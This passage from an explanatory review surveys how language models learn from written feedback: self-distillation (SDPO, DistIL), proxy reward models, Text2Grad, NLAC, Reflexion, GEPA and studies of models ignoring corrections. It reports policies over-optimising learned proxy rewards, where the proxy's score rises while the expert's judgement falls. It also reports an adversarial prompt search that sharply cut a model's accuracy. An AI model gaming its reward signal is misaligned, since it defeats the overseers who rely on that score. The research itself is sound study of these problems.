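| Error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt by the same model | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the answer under review | 39.3% | 44.5% |

With error output alone, the student stayed below the 41.2% that GRPO reached after 80 updates. Combining error output with a working solution was much better than using either alone, which suggests that the error message helps the model locate a mistake and the solution helps it fix it. Adding the original answer made results worse because the self-teacher tended to repeat it.

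The method also depends on how well the model can use information in its input, an ability that grows with size. In the Qwen3 family, SDPO barely beat GRPO on the smallest models and clearly beat it on the larger ones. On the older Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did worse than GRPO. Combining the two methods' advantages, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO's and 0.1 on SDPO's, helped the smallest Qwen3 model and slightly hurt the largest. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so these experiments do not show whether the trend continues.

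The self-teacher also needs some independence from the student. When it always used the student's latest weights, the best accuracy was 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Freezing it at the initial weights gave 48.8%, and updating it slowly toward the student's weights gave about 50%. Hübotter and colleagues also made training more stable by replacing the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the student and the teacher symmetrically by comparing each with the average of the two.

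### How a better teacher can lower the student's reward

SDPO relies on the idea that a student becomes better by moving towards a better teacher. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this can fail. The problem comes from the direction of the divergence. SDPO's basic loss measures the divergence from student to teacher, which researchers call reverse KL. For a small natural-gradient step, an idealised update that measures change in the probabilities themselves, the student's expected reward J changes by approximately

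ΔJ ≈ η · Cov( r, log[teacher probability / student probability] )

Here η is the step size, r is the reward, and the covariance is taken over answers the student samples. The reward rises if the answers the teacher favours more than the student does tend to be better. The formula does not include the teacher's average reward.

Agrawal and colleagues construct a case with three possible answers. The example below has the same structure, but the numbers and arithmetic are ours. The last two columns show the student after one step of size 0.1.

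| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a reverse-KL step | After a cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.068 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.404 | 0.360 |
| Mean reward | | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.332 | 0.368 |

The log ratios of teacher to student probability are 2.30, −2.48 and 0.25. Averaged over the student's answers, the log ratio is −1.29 and the reward times the log ratio is −0.63. The covariance between reward and log ratio is therefore −0.63 − 0.35 × (−1.29) ≈ −0.18, and the reverse-KL step lowers the mean reward from 0.350 to 0.332.

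The mediocre answer is worth more than the student's average, but the update sharply lowers its probability because the teacher assigns it only a twelfth of the probability the student does. Most of the freed probability goes to the bad answer, because the student is already seven times as likely to give the bad answer as the excellent one.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. If the teacher in this example stays fixed and the student keeps taking small steps, the mean reward falls to about 0.32 and then climbs to the teacher's 0.525, so the damage is temporary. But a real self-teacher usually changes during training, and training stops before the student matches it. The Jensen–Shannon version that SDPO used also lowers the reward in this example, but by less than a third as much for the same amount of probability taken from the mediocre answer.

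### Forward cross-entropy and credit for early choices

Agrawal and colleagues propose a different loss in a method they call DistIL, for distributional imitation learning. It builds on DAgger, an older method in which a learner acts and an expert shows what to do in the situations the learner reaches. DistIL minimises the forward cross-entropy:

L(θ) = −Σ_t Σ_ŷ π_T(ŷ | s_t) log π_θ(ŷ | s_t)

The teacher is π_T, and s_t is the request plus the student's answer so far. Each token's weight is now the teacher's probability for it, where reverse KL used a logarithm of a ratio. An idealised step moves the student in a straight line:

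new student = student + η (teacher − student)

Its expected reward then changes by η times the gap between teacher and student. In the three-answer example, the gap is 0.175, so a step of 0.1 raises the mean reward from 0.350 to about 0.368. The loss also needs only samples from the teacher, so in principle the teacher could be a person or a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden.

DistIL also accounts for how early decisions affect later ones. SDPO adjusts each token based only on the mismatch at that token. If an agent opens the wrong folder and then deletes files in it, the mismatch may not appear until the deletion begins, so SDPO does little to discourage opening the folder. DistIL adds a term to each token's update that reflects the average mismatch at all later positions, which makes choices that lead to later mismatches less likely.

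Agrawal and colleagues support this with a two-step task in which the full gradient yields an expected reward of 2/5 and the SDPO-style gradient yields 1/3. The result depends on where they placed the reward. The full gradient's extra term steers the student away from a branch where it cannot match the teacher, and the rewarded first action is on a different branch. If the first action on the avoided branch were rewarded instead, the full gradient would yield 1/5 and the SDPO-style gradient would still yield 1/3. The extra term helps when disagreement with the teacher indicates low reward, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

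DistIL usually beat SDPO in experiments. The science rows in the table average results across four fields. AIME25 is the 2025 edition of the mathematics competition used in AIME24.

| Test | GRPO | SDPO | DistIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 71.1% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Science, Olmo3-7B | 62.7% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B | 40.5% | 46.7% | 48.2% |
| AIME25, Qwen3-4B | 50.3% | 49.6% | 55.3% |
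| AIME25, Qwen3-8B | 66.9% | 68.3% | 71.1% |

For the mathematics tests, the models trained on 738 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 512 attempts. The teacher received reference solutions. GRPO left both models unchanged because every attempt failed. Models trained with DistIL or SDPO could still learn, although SDPO did not help the smaller model on AIME25.

These results support DistIL as a whole better than they support forward cross-entropy alone. The guarantee that the reward improves does not cover the full algorithm, since it assumes that the distribution of the student's partial answers stays the same. The algorithm includes a term for early choices because that distribution changes.

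In a test on materials science, cross-entropy without the extra term did worse than full DistIL. With Qwen3-8B, DistIL and SDPO scored almost the same in this field (76.2% and 75.9%), so cross-entropy alone may have had no advantage over SDPO there. SDPO was less stable in long runs, which is consistent with the theory, but Agrawal and colleagues do not report the covariance during training, and other causes are possible.

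### Critiques of social behaviour

The feedback in these experiments was an error message, a successful attempt or a reference solution. A comment such as "you gave in too quickly" is harder to use because it doesn't give a correct answer. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat such comments as privileged information, which a model has during training but not when it is used. Their model, DITTO, learns to simulate people, such as a chatbot user, a student who makes mistakes or a character from a novel.

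In DITTO, the model being trained writes a draft, and a language model acting as judge gives it a score and a critique covering qualities such as believability, keeping secrets and reaching the character's goals. The trained model then writes a revision with the critique in its input. GRPO compares drafts and revisions in one group. If two drafts score 0.2 and 0.4 and their revisions score 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the better answers more likely given the original request alone, much as RLTF-SD does. A second GRPO update, on the revisions only, trains the model to use critiques.

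This takes more computation than SDPO because the model has to write a new answer, but the new answer can take a completely different approach. SDPO can only adjust probabilities at each step of the first answer, which limits it when a whole conversation has the wrong tone.

Sun and colleagues tested DITTO on ten tasks. The underlying model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 0.533 on a scale from 0 to 1, GRPO raised this to 0.678, and DITTO reached 0.726. DITTO beat GRPO on eight tasks and was slightly worse on the other two, long role-play dialogues and imitating students' mistakes. In Sotopia, a game in which two characters with private goals negotiate, GRPO made the model worse at keeping secrets as training went on. DITTO preserved this ability better, which suggests that a critique can protect a quality that a single overall score does not show.

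Language models wrote all of these critiques and also scored some of the tests, including Sotopia, so part of the gain could come from learning what such judges reward. That would not explain the result on ToMi, where DITTO scored 0.93 and GRPO 0.82, because ToMi's questions about characters' false beliefs have fixed answers.

### Lost expressions of doubt

A teacher with privileged information can also reason in a way that only works with that information. Kim and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They chose 100 math problems that the model solved between an eighth and half of the time, and counted occurrences of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "perhaps". The full solution in the table includes the reasoning that led to it.

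| Added to the model's input | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Doubt markers per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the fall from 182.5 to 8.8 is due to shorter answers, but the count per thousand tokens still drops sharply, from about 14 to about 5. A model with the solution in its input has little need to check for mistakes or consider alternatives.

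The student has no solution to rely on. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers it had written unaided, and its AIME24 accuracy fell from 54.8% to 51.0%. Fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view lowered accuracy to 20.2%. Since every answer in both sets was correct, the difference must come from the reasoning in the answers.

SDPO had a similar effect. With full solutions in the self-teacher's input, the student's accuracy on AIME24 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Leaving the reasoning out of the solutions made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. The student and the self-teacher also diverged more than usual on words that express doubt, by up to 6.8 times the average at "Hmm", so the training loss penalizes such words especially heavily.

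Kim and colleagues tested whether the missing doubt causes the damage by running GRPO with a penalty. Whenever the model wrote one of the ten words, they capped that token's advantage at −0.5, even in a correct answer. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This supports the idea that removing doubt harms accuracy, but penalising any set of common words might do some harm, and a control with neutral words would strengthen the evidence. Asking the self-teacher to express more uncertainty brought its average to 31.4 markers per answer, but the student still lost much of its accuracy.

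Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, offer an explanation for why these words matter. A language model builds each step on the text so far, so a doubt expressed there can redirect the reasoning. When they cut off failed attempts partway and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", without saying what was wrong, around 15% of the attempts went on to reach the right answer. But the doubts that reasoning models raise on their own are mostly false alarms. When models began a correction without a visible error, their reasoning was actually wrong only about 24% of the time.

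This can explain why shorter, more confident answers did no harm in SDPO's original experiments. The chemistry questions came in only six types, and the programming set had 131 problems, which the model saw repeatedly. Most rechecking is unnecessary on tasks the model already knows well. Kim and colleagues varied the number of mathematics problems in training and found that SDPO learned quickly with up to 128 problems but fell behind GRPO with 512. On new competition problems, models trained with SDPO scored lower than the untrained model, even with the full training set of about 14,000 problems.

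The size of the loss depends on the setup. In Agrawal and colleagues' mathematics experiments, SDPO's teacher also had solutions in its input, yet AIME24 accuracy hardly changed, from 61.4% to 60.9% for the smaller model and from 75.9% to 76.9% for the larger. They reported the best result from the first 100 updates, which would hide a later decline. Their reference solutions may also have differed from the long reasoning that Kim and colleagues used, and the type of solution made a large difference in the table above.

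### From doubt about a solution to questions for a user

These findings concern doubt in mathematical reasoning, with teachers that had solutions in their input. The problems were complete, and the models had no user to ask. Kim and colleagues did not test whether self-distillation makes an agent ask fewer clarifying questions. The answer does not follow from their results, because a model's uncertainty about its own work ("Wait, is that correct?") is different from uncertainty about the request ("Do signed contracts count as reports?").

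SDPO's formula gives a reason to expect such an effect. Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.10 to asking about the contracts, and the feedback is then "keep anything signed". With that rule in the self-teacher's input, asking is unnecessary, so the self-teacher might give the question a probability of 0.01. The question's advantage would be log(0.01/0.10), or about −2.30, so the update would make asking less likely, even though asking was sensible given the original request.

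Whether this would be harmful depends on who makes the next request. If the same user always wants signed documents kept, the agent should learn the rule and stop asking. But if the next user wants the contracts deleted, the agent will have learned one person's preference and stopped asking the question that would have revealed this. The wording of the feedback also matters, since "you should have asked me first" would probably make the self-teacher more likely to ask. To test this, researchers could train the same agent with GRPO and with SDPO on corrections from several users, then count the questions each version asks when a new user leaves out a rule.

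## Turning critiques into rewards

Training on revisions or on a self-teacher's probabilities works best when feedback is available for a large share of attempts. A test suite can provide that much feedback, but an experienced editor cannot read a hundred thousand drafts. Another approach keeps ordinary reinforcement learning and uses a small number of critiques to build a proxy reward model, which imitates an expert's judgement and scores outputs during training.

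The main risk is over-optimisation. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the proxy scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. At first the expert's opinion of the work usually improves along with the proxy's score, but later the expert's opinion falls while the proxy's score keeps rising. In the folder example, a proxy might learn from critiques of attempts whose usual fault was deleting too much. It could then give full marks to an agent that deletes nothing, because no critique in its training data mentioned deleting too little.

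### Stopping when the expert's score falls

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, designed a training loop around this problem:

1. Train the policy against the proxy's scores, using a method close to GRPO.
2. Every 50 steps, have the expert grade about 100 outputs. Continue unless the expert's average score has clearly fallen.
3. If it has fallen, collect written feedback from the expert on the policy's current outputs.
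4. Update the proxy with this feedback and resume training.

They check often because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse. The feedback has to be fresh because the policy changes during training, and the proxy may never have been trained on criticism of the policy's newer faults.

Stronger language models, rather than humans, played the experts. In the first task, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 judged them. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, which Claude Opus 4.5 judged. Each expert wrote a detailed critique and gave a score from 0 to 100. The proxy started as a copy of the model being trained, so it was a much weaker judge than the expert.

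Ye and Benton report the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S_method − S_start) / (S_max − S_start)

Each S is the average score the expert gives. S_max is the score after training directly on the expert's grades, on the order of 100,000 of them. That training raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so a PGR of 35% means a gain of about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans.

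### Prompted and fine-tuned proxies

One way to update the proxy is to change only its instructions. The expert model read ten outputs, along with its own and the proxy's assessments of them, and wrote a rubric that lists criteria and explains how to score each. Ye and Benton generated many rubrics this way and averaged the scores from the three whose scores best matched the expert's. The other way is to fine-tune the proxy to reproduce the expert's full written assessment, including the score. The table gives the PGR and the reduction in expert-graded samples compared with training directly on the expert's grades.

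| Proxy | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric in the prompt | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | about 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, smaller datasets | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned, largest dataset | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The rubrics helped with stories, but almost all of the gain came from the first rubric. For plans, they did no better than giving Haiku the expert's grading instructions. Most of the expert's grades were used to choose among rubrics and check for over-optimisation, and few were used to write them.

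Fine-tuning worked much better in both tasks. The fine-tuned proxies stayed reliable for longer, so Ye and Benton updated them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall. In the smallest version for stories, the expert assessed 3,000 stories at the start and 1,500 more after every 500 training steps. Each step used 64 stories, so one batch of 1,500 assessments supported training on 32,000 stories.

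Even with a twentyfold reduction, a human expert would need to make about 7,500 assessments, which would take 1,250 hours at ten minutes each. This method may not work with far fewer, because fine-tuning the proxy on a small number of assessments made it agree less with the expert than it had before.

Ye and Benton also tested whether the later feedback mattered. They retrained the story policy from scratch against proxies saved at different stages. Proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round proxy, which was trained only on the untrained policy's stories, did not. All the proxies matched the expert's judgments about equally well on early stories. The difference appeared only after several hundred steps, when the policy was writing stories unlike those the first proxy was trained on.

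### Why proxies trained on scores failed sooner

To test whether the critiques mattered, Ye and Benton trained another proxy to predict only the expert's score, using as many graded stories as the largest fine-tuned version. Each update restored this proxy's agreement with the expert on current stories, but the policy over-optimised the proxy within 200 steps, and the agreement soon collapsed again.

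A likely reason is that many rules can fit the same scores. If the better stories in a batch happen to be longer, a proxy can predict their scores from length, and the policy can then exploit this by writing longer stories. A critique of a clichéd ending shows that the ending lowered the score. However, the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The score-only proxy produced a number directly, while the other proxy wrote an assessment first, so some of the difference may come from reasoning before grading.

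In another experiment, the proxy graded stories with the expert's comments, but not the expert's scores, in its prompt. Ye and Benton discarded any assessment that mentioned the comments, then fine-tuned the proxy to write the remaining assessments without seeing them, which is similar to self-distillation. This method closed about 80% of the gap, the same as when the prompt also included the expert's score. The comments were therefore enough to teach the proxy to grade, which matters because many people find it easier to explain a fault than to choose between scores of 62 and 67.

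Asking the expert about the outputs that the proxy judges worst may be no better than asking about random ones. Ye and Benton tried choosing stories where the proxy and the expert disagreed most about a story's quality relative to others on the same topic, and stories to which the proxy gave inconsistent grades. Neither method produced better-aligned proxies than random selection. They tested this only with prompts, which can include just five to ten assessed stories, and two prompts written from the same stories differed more than the selection methods did on average. Choosing by disagreement also saves little expert time, because the expert has to grade the whole pool first.

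The expert's grades can also give a rough forecast of whether a proxy will help. If an update changes each output's probability in proportion to the proxy's advantage A_proxy, the expert's average score J changes by approximately

ΔJ ≈ η · E[R_expert · A_proxy]

Here η is the step size, R_expert is the expert's score, and the average E is over the policy's outputs. The expert's score should rise if the expert also prefers the outputs that the proxy favours. In practice, this forecast was far too optimistic and usually predicted a rise even when the expert's score was falling. One possible reason is that the policy can suddenly start writing incoherent or overlong text, which a small-step approximation does not capture. The forecast therefore can't replace regular checks by the expert.

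The study covers two tasks, with one or two training runs per method. Claude Opus 4.1 was both teacher and examiner, so a PGR of 100% means that it graded the stories as highly as those from direct training, and human readers might disagree. Human experts would probably also grade less consistently than Opus 4.1, although its grades for the same story varied by a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

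### Text2Grad: rewarding particular phrases

Ye and Benton's proxy still gives one score to a whole story. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses critiques to reward or penalise particular phrases. GPT-4o reasons about an answer's quality, writes a critique, and quotes the phrases that the critique identifies as good or poor. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, learns to write the critique and quote the phrases, and then acts as the reward model.

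Each token t in a good phrase gets a reward δ_t of +1, each token in a poor phrase gets −1, and all others get 0. The basic update is:

Σ_t δ_t ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

If an agent handles forty files correctly and then deletes a contract, the deletion can get a reward of −1 without lowering the reward for the earlier steps. The full method uses PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm related to GRPO. PPO estimates an advantage for each token and gives each token some credit for later rewards.

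The table compares Text2Grad with PPO trained on a single score and with ILF, which trains on revised answers. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference summary, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge answers to general questions.

| Test | PPO | ILF | Text2Grad, phrases only | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Python programs (average of four tests) | 62.5% | 62.3% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
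| General questions (AlpacaEval) | 32.4% | 30.1% | 28.6% | 34.7% |

In the "phrases only" version, GPT-4o marked phrases without first explaining its judgement. On programs, the model trained this way scored below the 61.1% it had reached before reinforcement learning. Locating errors therefore helped only when the labels were good enough, and writing a critique first improved the labels. The critiques raised annotation costs slightly, but labelling all three datasets with GPT-4o still cost only about $73.

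Wang and colleagues also used human feedback on the summaries, which produced a ROUGE-L score of 0.286, close to the 0.291 with GPT-4o's critiques and above PPO's 0.262. This is evidence that the method can work with people's comments, though only on one task.

The reward model was rather inaccurate. On general questions, GPT-4o agreed with only 46% of the reward model's decisions to mark a token as poor, and the reward model found only 22% of the tokens GPT-4o had marked. Human annotators were more favourable, accepting 82% to 94% of the reward model's judgements depending on the task. Training still improved the policy, but a wrong label directly rewards or penalises the wrong text.

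Phrase rewards also handle omissions badly, because missing text has no tokens to penalise. In one of the paper's examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but the phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which are not obviously wrong. Similarly, when a user says "you should have asked me first", the method can only penalise what the agent did instead of asking. A negative reward makes that action less likely without indicating which alternative is better.

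### Natural Language Actor-Critic: predicting consequences in words

In a long task, an early action may cause a failure many steps later. Actor-critic methods address this by training a critic to evaluate each action. The critic usually predicts a number, Q(s, a), the total reward expected after taking action a in situation s. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (NLAC; Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this number with a short text. The critic predicts what will happen next, assesses whether the action was the best choice and, if it wasn't, suggests an improvement.

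Training the critic takes three steps. First, the agent acts and receives the next observation, such as a customer's reply or the output of a tool. The model then predicts how the task will continue and combines this prediction with the observation into one description. Finally, the critic learns to predict that description from only the original situation and action. Repeating this process passes information about later outcomes back to earlier actions.

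The model reads the critique and writes a revised action aʳ. Fine-tuning then minimises −log π(aʳ | s), so the policy learns to take the revised action without a critique. This resembles training on revised answers, but a trained critic provides the feedback at every step. The policy learns from the wording of the critique rather than from a score derived from it.

In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated customers and has to follow company rules. In one example, a customer wants to make a couple of exchanges, but the agent may modify an order only once. The agent is about to change the first item. The critic predicts that this will succeed but that a second change will fail, so the revised action is to first ask the customer to confirm that nothing else needs changing. A numerical critic could give the original action a low value, but the agent couldn't tell from that number that it should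 ask a question.

The table compares success rates for NLAC and two standard methods. The models trained on the retail tasks but not on the airline tasks. In 20 Questions, the agent has to identify a hidden object.

| Model and task | PPO | GRPO | NLAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 20 Questions | 17.2% | 18.4% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retail | 31% | 32% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, airline | 14% | 11% | 22% |
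| QwQ-32B, 20 Questions | 24.0% | 25.6% | 32.1% |
| QwQ-32B, retail | 52% | 49% | 56% |
| QwQ-32B, airline | 41% | 39% | 43% |

On τ-bench's customer service tasks, NLAC's lead over PPO was much smaller with the larger model, at four points or less. On mathematics, where the agent takes only one action, NLAC had no consistent advantage over the best alternatives.

Hong and colleagues also compared the written critic with a numerical one. A separate language model converted each critique into a probability of success. These probabilities explained 33% of the variation in retail outcomes, compared with 41% for the numerical critic and 18% for an untrained written critic. The numerical critic predicted success better, but the written critic could also suggest what to do differently.

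Another problem came from using the same weights to act, predict, criticise and revise, with a different prompt for each role. As training continued, the model became worse at following those prompts, and the score eventually collapsed to zero in every run. Hong and colleagues stopped training before this became noticeable. Penalising departures from the original model prevented the collapse but did not noticeably improve the final results.

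### What is lost in the conversion

A natural objection to reward models is that they reduce an informative critique to a number. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to earlier methods for training generative reward models, which write a critique of two answers and then choose the better one. Training usually rewards these models only for choosing correctly, and with two options they can often do so for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found flawed critiques behind 20% to 30% of correct choices across several models, and as many as 44% for one 7-billion-parameter judge. The paper's remedy is to give the judge a bonus when its main points match those in a person's critique, but this still reduces the person's critique to one number.

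EnGRICH keeps more of the content. It trains a second model on human critiques to list the key points that a good assessment should cover, and then checks which of them the judge's critique gets right. With m points correct, u missing and e misstated, the critique's quality is:

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Scored against human feedback, a critique that gets three points right, misses one and misstates one receives 6/9, or about 0.67. This score is added to the reward when the judge chooses the right answer. If the judge chooses wrongly on every attempt, it instead reads a list of the missing and misstated points and tries again, without being told which answer is better.

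The training data contained human critiques for 12,000 comparisons and only a label marking the better answer for another 48,000. EnGRICH outperformed the comparison methods on seven tests of reward models. These tests measure how well the judge chooses between answers, but Ye and Benton's results show that a proxy can agree with an expert at first and still fail as the policy changes.

The reply to this objection is that a trained reward model can score millions of outputs without more comments from the expert, whereas a critique of one story is of little direct use for revising the next. Ye and Benton's experiments only partly support this reply, because their proxies needed new feedback as the policy's writing changed. The experiments also suggest that converting critiques into scores loses less than it seems to, because critiques made the proxy more robust even though the policy received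 only the proxy's scores.

Turning a critique into a reward loses more information when the policy needs a specific rule such as "keep anything signed", which neither a low score nor Text2Grad's penalty contains. Building a reward model makes sense when thousands of attempts have to meet the same standard, such as good storytelling. Using one to teach an agent a single user's rule about one folder would take far more feedback than giving the agent the rule.

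## Following corrections within a conversation and remembering them

The simplest way to give an agent the rule "keep anything signed" is to leave it in the text the agent reads. The agent then acts according to π(y | x, c), where c is the critique, and its weights stay the same. One critique is enough, and it takes effect immediately.

The comment no longer affects the agent once the conversation ends or grows too long for the model to read in full, so the agent has to save the rule elsewhere. It can store a note to read before later attempts, or rewrite its prompt, the standing instructions it reads at the start of every task.

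### Reflexion: notes on failed attempts

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach that uses notes. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a language model reads both and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The actor reads this reflection before its next attempt. After deleting the contracts, the agent might write, "I deleted files by date without opening them. Next time I should check what each file is." The evaluator often reports only success or failure, so the model has to diagnose the mistake itself.

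One test used AlfWorld, a text game with household tasks such as chilling a tomato in the fridge. The evaluator was a simple rule that flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. With notes, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that started again without notes stopped improving after about six rounds and ended 22 percentage points lower. It often acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up. The notes almost eliminated this error.

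On 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, agents that retried without notes never solved a question they had failed the first time. Even with the relevant articles in its input, the agent got 39% of the questions wrong, and Reflexion raised its accuracy by 14 points. Some of that gain came from seeing the previous attempt, but adding a written reflection raised accuracy by eight points more than showing the attempt alone.

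In these experiments the agent retried the same task, so a note could help simply by recording the location of an object, such as a spatula. On HotpotQA, a program also compared each answer with the correct one to determine whether the agent should try again. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the model can evaluate itself. If it misdiagnoses a failure, its note will contain the same mistake.

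The memory also usually held only one to three notes, so new lessons soon pushed out old ones. A larger memory avoids this, but then the agent has to find the notes that apply. For example, a search for "old reports" might not retrieve the note "Keep anything signed," even though it applies to signed reports.

### GEPA and Feedback Descent: rewriting the prompt

A rewritten prompt can carry lessons from many tasks to new ones. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, do this for systems made of several language-model steps, each with its own prompt:

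1. Choose a version of the system from a pool and run it on a few training tasks.
2. Collect the text of the attempts, their scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
3. Have a language model read all this and rewrite the prompt for one step.
4. If the new version scores higher on the same tasks, add it to the pool and test it on a larger validation set.

The pool keeps versions that score best on at least one validation task, even if their average score is low. This prevents the search from getting stuck on one idea. Across four tests, GEPA averaged 61.3% with this method and 54.9% when it always rewrote the version with the best average.

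In one case, the original prompt was a one-line request for a search query. The rewritten prompt included an explanation that the first search usually covers only part of the question, so the second should look for what is missing instead of paraphrasing the question. If the first search returned the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the next query should name the region.

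*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses a simpler loop that keeps the best version so far and a history of all comments. A model reads both and proposes a new version. An evaluator compares it with the best one, picks the better of the two and explains why. The explanation goes into the history even when the new version loses. The same loop can improve any text, including the written formula of a molecule or code that draws a picture.

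The table compares both methods with GRPO, using Qwen3-8B. HoVer tests whether a system can check claims against several documents, IFBench tests whether it follows instructions precisely, and PUPA tests whether it can use an outside model without revealing private information.

| Test | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Feedback Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3% | 43.3% | 62.3% | 60.0% |
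| HoVer | 35.3% | 38.7% | 52.3% | 60.0% |
| IFBench | 36.9% | 35.9% | 38.6% | 38.8% |
| PUPA | 80.8% | 86.7% | 91.9% | 90.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3% | 38.0% | 32.0% | not reported |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% | not reported |

GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for each test, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051, most of them to compare candidate prompts. Lee and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from the GEPA paper, so their study does not independently confirm that GRPO does so badly here.

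GRPO was clearly better on AIME 2025, and RLTF, which also updates the weights, easily beat Feedback Descent on logic and grid puzzles. This is probably because a prompt can supply a missing rule or strategy but cannot give the model much skill in carrying it out. "Keep anything signed" is a missing rule, so it suits a note or a prompt well.

Users can read, correct or delete written lessons, and an agent can keep separate lessons for each user. Lessons written for one model can also help another. Prompts that GEPA generated for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0% to 62.0%, close to the 65.2% it reached with prompts generated for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

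But instructions can interact in unexpected ways. When GEPA also merged parts of different candidates, Qwen3-8B's score on IFBench fell to 28.2%, well below the original prompt's score. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues also reversed GEPA's objective to search for harmful prompts that still described the task correctly. One such prompt added trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins, and it reduced GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, a drop that someone reading the prompt would probably not expect. In most cases the model had printed the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of its answer.

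Feedback Descent also depends heavily on the quality of the comments. In a test of designing molecules that bind to proteins, the average score was 9.91 with full comments, 8.17 when the feedback was only which molecule was better, and 8.13 with no feedback. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the comments so that each described the wrong molecules, the score fell to 7.81, slightly worse than with no feedback.

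### When models don't use correct feedback

Notes and prompts help only if the model acts on them. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models act on feedback under favourable conditions. A model attempted a problem, and GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and sometimes a full solution, explained the mistake. A filter hid the final answer if the explanation contained it. The model then tried again, up to ten times.

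The five models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 4, generally did not reach the accuracy they would have reached by using all the valid feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds of feedback. On AIME 2024, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 percentage points below that level, or about five to seven of the 30 problems. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out.

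Detailed feedback did help. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 with explanations and about 47% when told only that its answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues also had o4-mini classify why Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved certain problems. It attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to resistance to clear, accurate feedback, depending on the test and the version of Claude. Human annotators agreed with its classifications 96% of the time.

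"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these failures, because a student can accept that a step is wrong and still be unable to do it correctly. On an unfamiliar form of multiplication, no model scored above 20% after ten attempts, which looks more like a lack of skill than resistance. The study does not separate the two causes well.

Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between a model's failure to use feedback and its confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of steps in the solution. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Sampling 25 answers and discarding the ones already tried helped, but did not fully solve the problem.

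The problem has continued in later models, especially small ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gave models flawed answers to improve, with and without a comment on the flaw. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, the comment raised the share of flaws fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The small model gained more, but even with the comment it failed to fix nearly half of the flaws.

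### Training on conversations with a teacher

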